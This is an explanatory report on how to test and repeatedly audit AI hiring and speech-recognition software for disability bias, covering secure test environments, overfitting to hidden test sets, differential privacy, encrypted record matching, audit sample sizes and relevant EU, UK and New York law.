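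Copies of the data make more sense for training, because developers have to process the material many times with their own tools. About 40 parties signed the data use agreement for the Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 competition, according to Zheng and colleagues. The organisers gave them recordings of 424 speakers to develop their systems and kept back recordings of another 100 for the test.

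### Letting the vendor work on the body's computers

1. The vendor names the employees who will run the test, and the body gives each of them a personal account.
2. The vendor uploads its software to the body's server, which already holds the recordings and has no connection to the internet.
3. The employees run the software there and examine the results.
4. They ask to take out a table of results, and one of the body's staff checks that it reveals nothing about individuals before releasing it.

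The named employees can hear the voices unless the body disables playback, but they can't easily take a copy away. The vendor's model sits on someone else's server, where the body's administrators could copy it, so the vendor will want a contract too.

The recordings are most likely to leak through exported files, which nobody at UK Biobank used to check. A table of error rates is easy to check, but nobody can tell by reading a trained model whether it retains traces of the voices. The body should therefore refuse to export any model that the vendor has trained on the recordings.

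A secure environment of this kind suits a vendor that knows its software fails and wants to find out why. An engineer could listen to the lowest-scoring answers and discover that the software treats a blocked word as a long hesitation, which she couldn't have learned from the scores alone.

### Submitting the software for scoring

1. The vendor packages its software so that it runs without contacting the vendor's computers, and sends it to the body.
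2. The body runs it offline on recordings that the vendor has never received.
3. The body compares the software's scores with the interviewers' ratings.
4. The vendor receives a short report giving the gap for mild and for severe stammers, with the number of people in each group.

Nobody at the vendor hears the recordings, so Article 4a's bar on access by other parties is not a problem. The body holds the vendor's software during the test, and the vendor can require it to delete the software afterwards. Only the report leaves the body, though even a few figures can reveal something about the speakers. The Illinois competition worked in much the same way. Teams submitted models, and a private server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications ran them on test recordings that never left the server.

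Many commercial products can't be packaged. An interview service may send the audio to another company's speech recogniser and the transcript to a third company's language model, so the vendor has neither model to hand over. The body would then have to send recordings to the live service, as Alsayegh and Masood did when they tested eight commercial speech services. Because the vendor could store the recordings, volunteers would need to agree separately to their being sent, and the contract should forbid the vendor to keep anything. Testing the live service also ensures that the body tests the product employers actually use, since a vendor that submits a package could prepare one version for the test and sell another.

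The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has used a cheaper variant, described in *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022). Participants signed a licence, received the test recordings, ran their systems themselves and sent back the outputs for scoring. The institute withheld the answers. It also withheld the source of the recordings until December 2021 so that participants could not tune their systems to it. This variant does not protect the speakers' privacy, because every participant can hear the recordings.

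For interview software, the best default is for the organization that holds the volunteers' data to run and score the test itself, because volunteers who would not let a software company hear them may still let a charity run a test. This approach does not extend to real applicants, because someone must match their disability labels to an employer's decisions, which can be done with encrypted matching.

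### How a hidden test set wears out

A vendor can tune its software to recordings it has never heard if it receives a score each time it submits a version. Suppose the body checks, for 50 speakers, whether the software and the human interviewers agree on who should pass. The vendor submits 20 versions. Each would agree with the interviewers on about 80% of speakers in general, and the versions make unrelated mistakes. By luck alone, the best of them will typically agree on about 45 of the 50. The vendor can then advertise 90% agreement for software that is no better than the other 19 versions. If it builds its next 20 versions on that one, the overstatement grows.

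A vendor that repeatedly adjusts its system to improve its score on the same hidden test can end up fitting that particular test, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, explains that the usual statistical guarantees are no longer useful once the number of submissions reaches the number of test examples. One half of the Illinois competition's test had 7,601 recorded utterances, but they came from only 50 speakers, and recordings of the same person resemble each other. If each speaker counts as one example, a vendor that submits often could reach the limit of 50 submissions within weeks.

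Full protection against tuning to the test set takes far more data than any disability collection has. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that measuring ten versions to within one percentage point, with 99% certainty, takes 38,000 examples if no version depends on earlier results and 380,000 if each one may. These are worst-case figures, and a body can accept more uncertainty, but a small test set is unreliable even before anyone tunes to it. The competition's off-the-shelf baseline model got 14.97% of words wrong on one half of the test and 17.82% on the other. Most of that difference probably comes from which 50 people were in each half.

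Experience with large public tests is more encouraging. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers collected new images in the same way as those in two image-recognition tests, accuracy fell, but newer systems still did better than older ones. The paper's explanation is that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a vendor testing 20 versions would have fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score. But those tests contain thousands of images from a broad population and usually produce a single score, whereas a disability test has few people and needs a separate result for each condition and severity.

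Those separate results make tuning easier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that a test reporting a fixed number of results needs a test set that grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of results grows in proportion to that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions require ten times as many examples.

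They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Their program submitted random mixtures of two models and used the feedback once to choose a final mixture. They then compared the final mixture's rank on the reused questions with its rank on fresh ones. It came first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones in 49% of trials when the benchmark released a new overall score only if it broke the record. The figure was 95% when the benchmark also released results by task for any submission that no earlier one had matched on every task.

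The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, which no holding body would allow, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But a report covering five conditions at three degrees of severity contains 15 results, more than any of the benchmarks they attacked gives. Reporting only an average would protect the test but hide which groups the software fails.

A body can avoid that choice by separating practice from the final test. During development, it could give the vendor a single overall score and update it only when a new version clearly beats the vendor's previous best. This rule, known as the Ladder, comes from the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. The body would then report results for each group separately, but only once, for the version that will go on sale, using speakers who weren't used for the earlier scores. In the Illinois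 competition, teams could similarly see their results on 50 speakers while it was running, but results on the other 50 decided the final ranking.

Limiting submissions also helps. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a public leaderboard for search systems that restricts repeated entries and records how often each institution submits. The three most active institutions had made 12, 11 and 7 submissions, and the best entry came from an institution that had made only two. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) gives a way to estimate how many submissions an organiser can safely allow, but describes the result as a ballpark figure. A body with 50 speakers per test might allow each vendor five practice runs a year and publish how many the vendor used.

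Eventually the body needs new speakers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into practice material after a round of testing. At the Illinois project's rate of $180 a person, paying 50 new speakers a year would cost $9,000, before recruitment and transcription. Volunteers who agreed only to tests run by the body have not agreed to let developers have their recordings afterwards, so the body has to ask for this on the consent form. For a rare condition, there may be no second group of 50 to recruit, so the body should test on those speakers only when a vendor has finished its product.

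Withholding test data can make results harder to compare. The Illinois project had not released speech pathologists' ratings for its original test set. According to *Beyond Intelligibility* (2026), researchers who wanted to predict those ratings from the project's recordings used the 61 speakers of the validation set as their test instead, so other researchers can't compare those results directly with scores on the official test.

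### Codes, minimum group sizes and noise

A holding body usually protects the people in its data by replacing names with codes, refusing to report on very small groups, or adding random noise to its results, but each of these is harder when a disability is rare.

Suppose the vendor's staff, working on the body's server, can see a table of 300 speakers with various conditions. Codes replace the names, but the table gives each person's sex, region (one of 15) and five-year age band (one of 12), along with the diagnosis and a clinician's rating. Sex, region and age band allow 360 combinations. If each speaker were equally likely to have any of these, about 130 would be the only person with their combination. One of the vendor's engineers knows from a social media post that a former colleague took part. She is 52 and lives in the north. He finds the only row that fits and learns that she has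 Parkinson's disease, which she has told nobody at work.

Removing the three columns would stop him, but a voice can identify the speaker without them. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (2022) tested speaker-recognition software on more than 3,800 people. Overall, the software matched disordered speech to its speaker more easily than healthy speech. Adults with dysphonia, a voice disorder, were at particular risk, while people with dysarthria were about as recognisable as healthy speakers. The condition that brings someone into the dataset may therefore also help to identify them.

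The body could alter the voices to protect the speakers' privacy. *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits* (2024) tested automatic alteration on the speech of more than 2,700 people and found a good balance between privacy and usefulness, although the alteration changed features that doctors use for diagnosis. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) warns that automatic scores for privacy and usefulness aren't enough to approve such a method, because clinicians judge speech by listening. Similarly, if the alteration smooths out a strained voice, interview software may pass a test that it would fail with the real speaker. It seems better to keep the real voices and not let the vendor hear them.

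Minimum group sizes help protect people in published results, but they aren't enough on their own. Suppose a body that won't report on any group of fewer than ten reports that a speech recogniser got 30% of words wrong on average for 11 speakers with ALS. One of them withdraws her consent, and the body deletes her recordings, runs the test again and reports 26% for the remaining ten. Both reports follow the rule, but anyone can now calculate that the recogniser got 70% of her words wrong (11 × 30 − 10 × 26 = 70). A colleague who knows that she withdrew can conclude that her speech is severely impaired. When someone leaves, the body should wait to rerun a published test until it has a new version of the software and some new speakers.

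Raising the minimum to 20 would make such calculations less revealing but would also remove the ALS group from the report. Too few of the competition's 50 final test speakers had Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke for Zheng and colleagues to analyse those groups separately.

Differential privacy gives a precise limit on what a result can reveal about one person. A procedure $M$ that turns a dataset into a published result is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results $S$,

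$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a person's data was included or what that data contains. The body protects this information by adding random noise to the result. If it caps each speaker's error rate at 100%, one person can change the average for $n$ people by at most $1/n$. The standard method then adds noise with a typical size of $1/(n\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that is a third of a percentage point for 300 speakers and ten points for ten speakers. Ten points of noise would hide the woman's withdrawal, but also most differences between good and bad software.

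Repeated reports make this worse, because each one reveals a little more. If the body wants to keep the total at $\varepsilon = 1$ over ten reports, each report can use only 0.1. The typical noise for ten speakers then rises to 100 points, which makes the figure meaningless. For 300 speakers it would be about three points, which the body might accept. The noise also slows down tuning to the test. Allouah and Duchi's remedy combines noise with a version of the Ladder rule for several results.

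No setting of these tools gives ten people both strong privacy and an exact published result. The body can still use the exact figures internally and tell the vendor that its software is unsuitable for people with ALS. It can also ask the ten speakers for permission to publish the exact average, after explaining that someone who knows them might work out their individual results. Some will agree because they want the failure to be public, but one refusal should be enough to keep the figure private.

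### The European Health Data Space

The EU has designed a public system that lets people work on sensitive data without receiving a copy. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, which gives patients access to their own records and lets others reuse health data. Hospitals and other holders must make their data available for reuse, and each member state must designate at least one public authority, called a health data access body, to decide who may use it.

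Suppose a company makes software that transcribes medical consultations and wants to know how it performs for patients with dysarthria. Speech clinics keep recordings in their patients' files. The company would go through these steps:

1. It applies to the access body, explaining its purpose, the data it needs, who will see the data, and why anonymous data would not be enough.
2. The access body has three months to decide and can take three more. It publishes the application and its decision, with reasons.
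3. If it agrees, it issues a permit that names the people allowed to see the data and lasts for at most ten years, with one possible extension.
4. The clinics have three months to deliver the data, which the access body can extend by three, and the access body normally has two more to make it available.
5. The named people work in a secure environment that logs what they do. They can take out only non-personal data, after the access body has checked it.
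6. The company publishes its results within 18 months of finishing, and the access body deletes the data from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

The company could wait eight months for the data, or 14 if everyone uses the extensions, which is slow for a firm that updates its software every few weeks. But the penalties for misuse are serious. A company that tries to identify patients, or takes personal data out of the environment, can face a fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the access body can exclude it for up to five years.

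The company could instead request anonymous statistics and never see the underlying data. That resembles submitting software for scoring, but the Regulation does not oblige an access body to run a company's model. *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments relating to the secondary use*, a legal study, argues that the drafters left the Regulation ambiguous on key points. For example, an access body and a company might disagree over whether an average for eight patients is anonymous.

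The system does not depend on consent. People's data is available unless they opt out, which they can do without giving a reason. This brings in people who would never volunteer for a recording project. Binns and Kirkham's trusted space, by contrast, relies on people choosing to disclose.

### Whether a disability body could use it

Interview software would probably not qualify. The Regulation permits six purposes. Three are reserved for public authorities, and the others are education in health or care, the improvement of care, and scientific research related to health or care. The research purpose explicitly includes testing algorithms, but *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing an algorithm is not a purpose in itself and must serve research related to health or care. The guideline,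 which comes from national health agencies and is not binding, accepts bias testing for scientific or healthcare innovation. The transcription company could therefore apply, but a vendor of interview software would struggle to show any connection to health care.

The Regulation also forbids users from basing decisions about job offers on the data, and Andacheh and colleagues treat recruitment filters that sort people by health as a warning sign. A bias test doesn't make hiring decisions, so the ban probably doesn't cover it, but the test would still need to serve one of the six purposes. A university studying how automated rejections affect the health of people who stammer might have a better case.

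The system also leaves out much disability data. Organisations in health care and care must share data, as must those that develop products or do research for these sectors, and makers of wellness apps. "Care" includes professional help with daily activities for people with impairments, so a home care company could be covered if its records fit one of the listed categories. The system does not cover an employer's file on workplace adjustments or a stammering association's membership list. An adult who stammers and has never seen a speech therapist may not appear in the data.

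A holding body might still come under the Regulation in two ways. If it registers as a data altruism organisation and processes health data in a secure environment, that environment must meet the same security standards as an access body's, including named users and logs kept for at least a year. If it does research related to health care, such as testing the transcription software, it may become a holder that has to make data available. An access body could then require it to supply recordings for a company's project, even though the volunteers had agreed only to tests by the holding body. Volunteers could opt out, but they would need to know about the risk in advance, so the consent form should mention it.

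Unless national law includes them, individuals are exempt, as are businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. The exemption would cover a small disability body.

Nobody can apply yet. Member states have until 26 March 2027 to name their access bodies, and the rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029. For data from research cohorts and health surveys, which would probably include a disability body's recordings, the rules apply from 26 March 2031, and only once the researchers have published their first results.

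## Repeated discrimination audits of systems in use

Tests on volunteers' recordings can show that interview software tends to mark down people who stammer, but not what happened to applicants for a particular job. To find that out, an auditor has to compare the results of those with and without a speech impairment, and repeat the comparison as conditions change.

The records needed for an audit are split between two organisations. The employer has every applicant's score and knows who got through, but mostly doesn't know which applicants stammer. The holding body has records of people who chose to tell it they stammer, but doesn't know which jobs they applied for. Neither can work out a pass rate for applicants who stammer on its own. Fairness software doesn't solve this, because the open toolkits from Microsoft, IBM, Google and LinkedIn all need the tester to supply the demographic data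 (*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, 2020).

### Linking the records through a third party

Reuben Binns had worked on this problem before he and Kirkham proposed trusted spaces. He and the legal scholar Michael Veale wrote *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017), which suggests that trusted third parties store the sensitive data needed for an audit, according to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*. For interview software, the linking could work like this:

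1. The employer gives every applicant a random code and a link to the holding body's website.
2. An applicant who stammers enters her code there and agrees to the use of her status label in the audit. If the body already knows about her stammer, she needn't describe it again.
3. After the hiring round, the employer sends the body every code with its score and decision, but no names.
4. The body matches the codes and calculates the pass rate for applicants with a recorded speech impairment and for everyone else.
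5. It sends the employer the two pass rates and deletes the matched list.

The employer never learns who stammers, provided it can't see who followed the link. It also handles no disability data, so it doesn't need to rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, whose conditions would stop it from passing labelled records to anyone. It still needs a lawful basis for sending the scores and has to tell applicants that it sends them.

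However, the body now knows that a particular woman who stammers applied to this employer and failed. It could avoid learning this by sending its labels, listed by code, to a separate auditor who receives the scores from the employer. The auditor would see codes and results but no names.

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, name two drawbacks of relying on a trusted third party. People must reveal their status to it and trust it to protect the data from hackers, and the developer must show it a model that may be a trade secret. Trade secrets are less of a problem in an audit of decisions, because the employer can send scores without the software. Disclosure is still a problem, probably most of all for the people who hide their disability most carefully.

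### Matching under encryption

Kilbertus and colleagues use secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing their data to each other. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes.

Each applicant splits her own label into two numbers that mean nothing separately. Suppose the label $z$ is 1 if she stammers and 0 if she doesn't. Her browser picks a random number $r$ below some limit $q$, sends $r$ to the holding body, and sends $z-r$ to the employer, adding $q$ if the result is negative. Anyone with both numbers can add them, subtract $q$ if necessary, and recover the label. Anyone with only one has a random number. Kilbertus and colleagues set $q$ at $2^{64}$, but 100 is enough to show the arithmetic with four applicants:

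| Applicant | Label | Employer's number | Holding body's number | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 64 | 37 | No |
| B | 0 | 18 | 82 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 96 | 5 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 39 | 61 | Yes |

The employer tells the body the codes of the applicants who passed. The employer then adds its own numbers for B, C and D, which makes 153, and keeps the last two digits, 53. The body does the same with its numbers and gets 48. The two results add up to 101, which ends in 01, so one of the three people who passed stammers. The same calculation for all four applicants gives 02, so two of them stammer. One of the two who stammer passed, as did both of those who don't.

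An audit's result can reveal how an individual applicant did. If only two applicants stammer and one of them passed, anyone who knows which one passed also knows that the other failed. Encryption protects the data that goes into a calculation but not what people can deduce from the result, so an encrypted audit still needs a minimum group size.

The protocol of Kilbertus and colleagues lets a regulator and a developer jointly check whether a model meets a fairness rule, without the regulator seeing the model or either of them reading anyone's disability label. The regulator then keeps a digital fingerprint of the approved model, so a rejected applicant can later ask the regulator to check whether that model would have given her the same result. This is useful for repeated audits because a vendor could pass the check with one version and sell another. The protocol can't prevent the switch,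 but it can expose it when someone challenges a decision that the approved model would not have made.

On five real datasets of 512 to 65,536 records each, the fairness check took less than a second. Training a new model to satisfy the rule took between one minute and nearly two hours on a laptop. The models were simple, with at most 62 inputs, and far smaller than software that analyses video.

One dataset contained a sensitive group with only ten positive cases. Training under the fairness rule tended to fail on that dataset, with the model moving towards rejecting everyone. A vendor that tries to correct for a rare speech impairment in the same way could have the same problem.

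The protocol assumes that the two parties don't collude. If an employer and the holding body combined their numbers, they could read every label, which is another reason to keep the body independent of the companies it audits. Kilbertus and colleagues say that more sophisticated protocols would be needed if collusion were a concern. They also treat each sensitive trait as a yes-or-no question, although they think the method could be extended. A body that wanted to compare mild and severe stammers would have to ask two questions. The labels also can't be checked for accuracy, because nobody can read them.

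Meta has since built a similar system to look for racial bias in its products. According to the UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023), several outside custodians do the calculations on de-identified data and return the results in encrypted form, so Meta never sees identifiable demographic data. Large technology companies can afford this. A charity with a handful of staff would need someone to build and maintain the software, and would find the random codes much easier to run.

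### How many applicants an audit needs

Suppose that interview software passes 30% of applicants without a speech impairment and 20% of those with one. An auditor wants to detect the gap with the usual safeguards, meaning a 5% risk of seeing a gap that isn't there and an 80% chance of noticing one that is. If the comparison group is very large, the number of affected applicants the auditor needs is

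$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_0$ is 0.3 and $p_1$ is 0.2. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The answer is about 153.

If 1% of applicants have a speech impairment and a third of them disclose it, only one applicant in 300 supplies a label, and the auditor needs about 45,900 applicants to get enough labels. An employer with 500 applicants a year would take 92 years to reach that number, but 92 such employers using the same software would reach it together in one year. An audit with only 50 labelled applicants would miss a ten-point gap about two times in three, and the employer could present the result as evidence that the software does not discriminate. An auditor should therefore publish the margin of error, which would be about 11 points either way with 50 labelled applicants.

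Pooling results across employers can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose one employer passes half of its applicants and another passes a tenth, and neither treats people with speech impairments differently. If other applicants divide evenly between the two, 30% of them pass. If three quarters of the applicants with speech impairments choose the stricter employer, only 20% of them pass. The pooled figures show the same ten-point gap as before. If most applicants with speech impairments chose the more lenient employer instead, pooling could hide real discrimination. The auditor should compare the two groups within each employer and then average the differences, so the holding body has to know which employer each code came from.

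An audit needs fewer people if it compares scores instead of pass rates, because a pass rate ignores how narrowly someone failed. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, pass rates of 30% and 20% mean the average scores are about a third of a standard deviation apart. Detecting that difference takes about 80 labelled applicants, roughly half as many as comparing pass rates does, but it is possible only if the employer has kept the scores and not just the decisions.

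### What hidden cases do to the result

Applicants who keep their disability private are counted in the comparison group. This barely affects an audit of a rare impairment, because they are a tiny part of that group, but it matters more when the auditor looks at all disabilities together. Suppose that 20% of applicants have a disability, a third of them disclose it, and the pass rate is 20% for applicants with a disability and 30% for the rest. The 13.3% of applicants with an undisclosed disability make up a seventh of the comparison group and lower its pass rate to about 28.6%. The measured gap shrinks from 10 points to about 8.6.

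This audit would need only about 3,300 applicants, which a single large employer might have. But it would provide little evidence about any particular impairment, because it would group people who stammer with wheelchair users, and software that scores voices may treat wheelchair users like anyone else.

The calculation also assumes that people who hide a disability do as badly as those who disclose it. But if someone hides a stammer well, the software may not detect it either. If all the applicants who hid a disability passed 30% of the time, the audit would correctly measure a ten-point gap for those who disclosed, but the gap for everyone with a disability would be only 3.3 points. The auditor cannot tell from the audit's own data whether this assumption holds. The holding body could look for clues by asking volunteers who normally hide their stammer to take a practice interview.

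### Running the audit again

A single audit goes out of date when the vendor changes the software, but repeated audits increase the chance of a false alarm. If the software treats both groups alike, each audit at the 5% standard still has a 5% chance of reporting a gap. With quarterly audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% over one year and 64% over five. The auditor can allow for this by applying a stricter standard to each audit. Splitting the 5% over four audits raises the number of labelled applicants needed per audit from 153 to about 220.

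Few vendors will leave a product unchanged until 66,000 people have applied. For rare impairments, an auditor could combine data from several versions and disclose this, or use real decisions mainly to check whether the gap found in tests on recordings also appears in practice. A holding body that has both the recordings and the real decisions can make that comparison. It must also decide how long to keep matched records, because deleting them after each audit protects people but prevents it from combining them with records from the next one. It could delete the records but keep each employer's totals, which are enough to calculate a combined gap.

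Companies that run such audits themselves need internal safeguards. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) lists several, including letting people decide whether to share their data, reviewing each proposed use, and making a specific team responsible for oversight. These measures are sensible, but an applicant can't see whether an employer follows them.

### What Airbnb measured

The home rental company Airbnb has run something close to a repeated audit since 2020. Its Project Lighthouse measures whether American guests of different perceived races are equally likely to get a booking. Hosts rather than software decide most of these requests, but the measurement problem is the same because Airbnb has the decisions and doesn't record race.

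The UK government's report describes the method. Airbnb prepares guests' first names and photographs so that each person's record looks like several others (k-anonymity). A research partner, bound by a confidentiality agreement, uses these to assign each guest a perceived race. Airbnb then alters the returned data until every group of matching records contains several races, so that finding someone's group doesn't reveal their assigned race. After that, it compares the racial groups. Airbnb has published explanations of the method and says it aims to make the code open.

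The first results, for 2021, came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to Fortune (2022). Guests the partner perceived as Black booked successfully 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for those it perceived as white. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports rates of 94.8% and 96.2% for 2023, narrowing the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

Airbnb credits the narrower gap to several changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval and displaying pending requests more prominently so that fewer went unanswered. Without a control group, nobody can say how much each change contributed. The improvement also looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. In 2021 Black guests were 46% more likely than white guests to have a booking fail (8.6% against 5.9%), and in 2023 they were still 37% more likely (5.2% against 3.8%). Booking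 became easier for everyone, which shrinks the gap in percentage points even if the relative disadvantage hardly changes. An auditor of hiring software should publish both the percentage-point gap and the relative difference in failure rates.

Airbnb's project shows that a company can measure discrimination repeatedly, publish the results and act on them, but it doesn't show how to do this for disability. Airbnb's partner could judge perceived race from a photograph because hosts also do. A photograph doesn't show a stammer, dyslexia or depression. A vendor of interview software could perhaps detect a stammer in the recording, but it would be creating health data about people who chose not to disclose their stammer. The UK government's survey found that people were more comfortable with organisations inferring their age than their disability. Airbnb also has far more decisions to study than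 almost any employer. The company itself decides what to measure and when to stop measuring.

### The intermediaries the UK government hoped for

The UK government's 2023 report came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, its advisory unit on data and AI. It asked whether independent organisations could supply demographic data for bias checks, and described three ways to do it:

- **The intermediary passes the data on.** A user of a service follows a link to the intermediary and gives her details, or lets it reuse details she gave before. The intermediary shares them with the service provider, which runs its own audit. It can share only group totals, or let the provider analyse the data on the intermediary's computers.
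- **The intermediary does the audit.** The provider hands over its own records and receives only the results.
- **Each person keeps her own data.** She stores it in a personal data account and decides which providers may use it.

A body that holds disability data would do best to run the audit itself, since a provider that receives people's disability status could misuse it. People have the most control when they hold their data in personal accounts, but an auditor who needs 153 people with a speech impairment would have to ask each of them separately. The report favours several intermediaries over one that holds everything, because the data is sensitive. That is reasonable for ethnicity, but with a rare disability, five competing bodies might each have 30 labelled applicants, and none would have enough unless they agreed to combine their totals.

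The government knew of no organisation in the UK that offered such a service. It said nobody had a strong incentive to start one. Providers check for bias for legal and ethical reasons, which don't create much commercial demand, and a newcomer would have to earn the public's trust while handling risky data. Public opinion was a smaller obstacle. In a survey for the report, 65% of people were comfortable giving demographic data to a third party so that organisations could check their systems for fairness. Their first choice for that role was a consumer rights organisation, and their last was a large technology company. Only 36% were fairly comfortable with providers guessing their characteristics from other data. These answers concern demographic data in general, and people willing to give their age may not want to disclose a condition such as epilepsy.

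The report also describes a way to test a live service without using anyone's personal data. In 2022 the advice charity Citizens Advice requested car insurance quotes for 649 invented people with different names and postcodes. Names made no significant difference within a postcode, but average quotes were higher in areas where many Black or South Asian people lived, and crime, accident and deprivation rates did not explain the difference. Testers can repeat this kind of audit at any time, but, like tests with invented CVs, it only works for traits that can be conveyed on a form.

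The government hoped that its Fairness Innovation Challenge would produce pilots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave more than £465,000 to four projects, which ended in March 2025. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes no new intermediary in the results and reports that two of the projects created synthetic data so that they didn't need real people's. For example, the company Coefficient Systems generated CVs that differed only in the applicant's name and found racial and gender bias in the language models that ranked them.

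The Open University's project came closest to a repeated disability audit. The university's software supports more than 200,000 students by predicting which of them are at risk and alerting their tutors. Researchers tested it in live use and found varying degrees of gender and disability bias across courses. They concluded that a university must monitor fairness continuously, because it changes over time and between groups of students. They could do this without a separate body to hold the disability data, presumably because students tell the university about a disability to get support. Employers rarely have such records for applicants.

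The researchers could also use a measure that employers usually can't. Equal opportunity, one of their two measures, compares how often the software is right about students who actually belong to the group it is trying to identify. They could calculate it because a university eventually learns how every student did. An employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have worked, so it usually has to compare pass rates, which can't show whether a gap comes from a biased score or a real difference in suitability.

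British policy on data intermediaries has since moved in another direction. The UK government's call for evidence in spring 2025 received 59 full responses (*Data intermediaries*, 2025). DSIT's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) opened a consultation in June on removing obstacles for organisations that exercise people's data rights on their behalf. Its summary mentions slow access requests and doubts about whether people can delegate their rights, but not bias audits. Clearer rules on delegation would still help a holding body that wanted to ask employers for its members' scores.

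### What group statistics miss

As in tests on recordings, averages hide differences between severity levels, and an auditor of real decisions can't recruit more people to fill a small group. If a third of the 153 labelled applicants have severe stammers, that group has only 51 people. An auditor would notice if none of them passed, but couldn't measure a modest gap in pass rates.

The scores leave out applicants who gave up when they saw that the interview was automated, and those who asked for a human interviewer and got one. If the software works worst for these people, their absence improves its figures. The employer should therefore tell the auditor how many applicants abandoned the interview and how many asked for an alternative, and provide their codes.

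The most serious omission is the duty to each person. Reasonable adjustment depends on one applicant's circumstances, and an employer can break that duty while its software treats the group fairly. Suppose an applicant with a stammer asks for more time, the employer ignores her, and she fails. Even if ten other applicants who stammer pass without help and the pass rates are equal, she still has a claim. D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue is partly of this kind. Pass rates would not settle whether Intuit should have given her the accommodation she asked for.

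UK law has a further protection that doesn't require a claimant to show that others in her group did worse, or to compare herself with anyone. Binns and Kirkham explain that an employer discriminates if it treats someone unfavourably because of something that arises from a disability, unless it can justify the treatment. An applicant rejected for long pauses would have to show that her stammer caused the pauses and that they had more than a trivial influence on the rejection. An explanation of her own score would help her more than an audit of 45,900 applicants. As with reasonable adjustments, the employer is liable only if it knew, or ought to have known, of the disability.

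An auditor can check some aspects of individual treatment by recording how many adjustments applicants requested, how many the employer granted and how long it took. The auditor would learn more by reading a sample of refused requests. The holding body could also ask some applicants directly, since it already has permission to contact them.

More broadly, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) dispute that better methods and enough data can overcome discrimination. They argue that the technical work largely ignores who governs the data and how sorting people into categories can itself harm them. This is a good reason not to let an employer treat a small gap as proof of fairness, but it doesn't justify leaving the gap unmeasured.

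### Who can compel an audit

Most employers won't pay for audits that could produce evidence against them, so someone must have the power to require them. New York City has one of the few laws requiring regular audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

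The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool selects 20% of one group and 30% of the group with the highest rate, the first group's ratio is 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but New York City doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with a low ratio.

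The audit leaves out disability. Its categories follow those that many American employers already report to the federal government, while the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts what employers may ask applicants about a disability. Adding disability to the list wouldn't be enough, because the city's rules let an auditor exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Applicants who disclose a speech impairment would make up far less than that. The rules do let an employer rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data if it contributed its own, which is a useful idea for a holding body.

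Public bodies in the UK must consider how their policies affect equality, which Binns and Kirkham describe as an active duty to investigate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning should apply to a council that scores disabled people's benefit claims. Private employers have no such duty, although Binns and Kirkham think most could hardly comply with equality law without checking their systems.

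In the EU, equality bodies are the most likely to demand an audit. These are national institutions that help victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment. Two 2024 directives set minimum standards for them, which member states had until June 2026 to apply. Directive 2024/1499 covers several grounds, including disability in employment, while Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work. When an equality body investigates suspected discrimination, it must have effective rights to obtain the information and documents it needs. It then gives an opinion or, if national law allows, a binding decision.

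An equality body could use these rights to demand the scores of everyone who applied to an employer, but not status labels that the employer doesn't have. The holding body has some of those labels but can't demand scores. Together they could do the audit if national law let the equality body send scores to the holding body and if applicants had agreed to this use of their labels. The directives don't help people with dyslexia who are marked down by a lender's software, because they protect against disability discrimination only in employment, though some countries' own laws go further.

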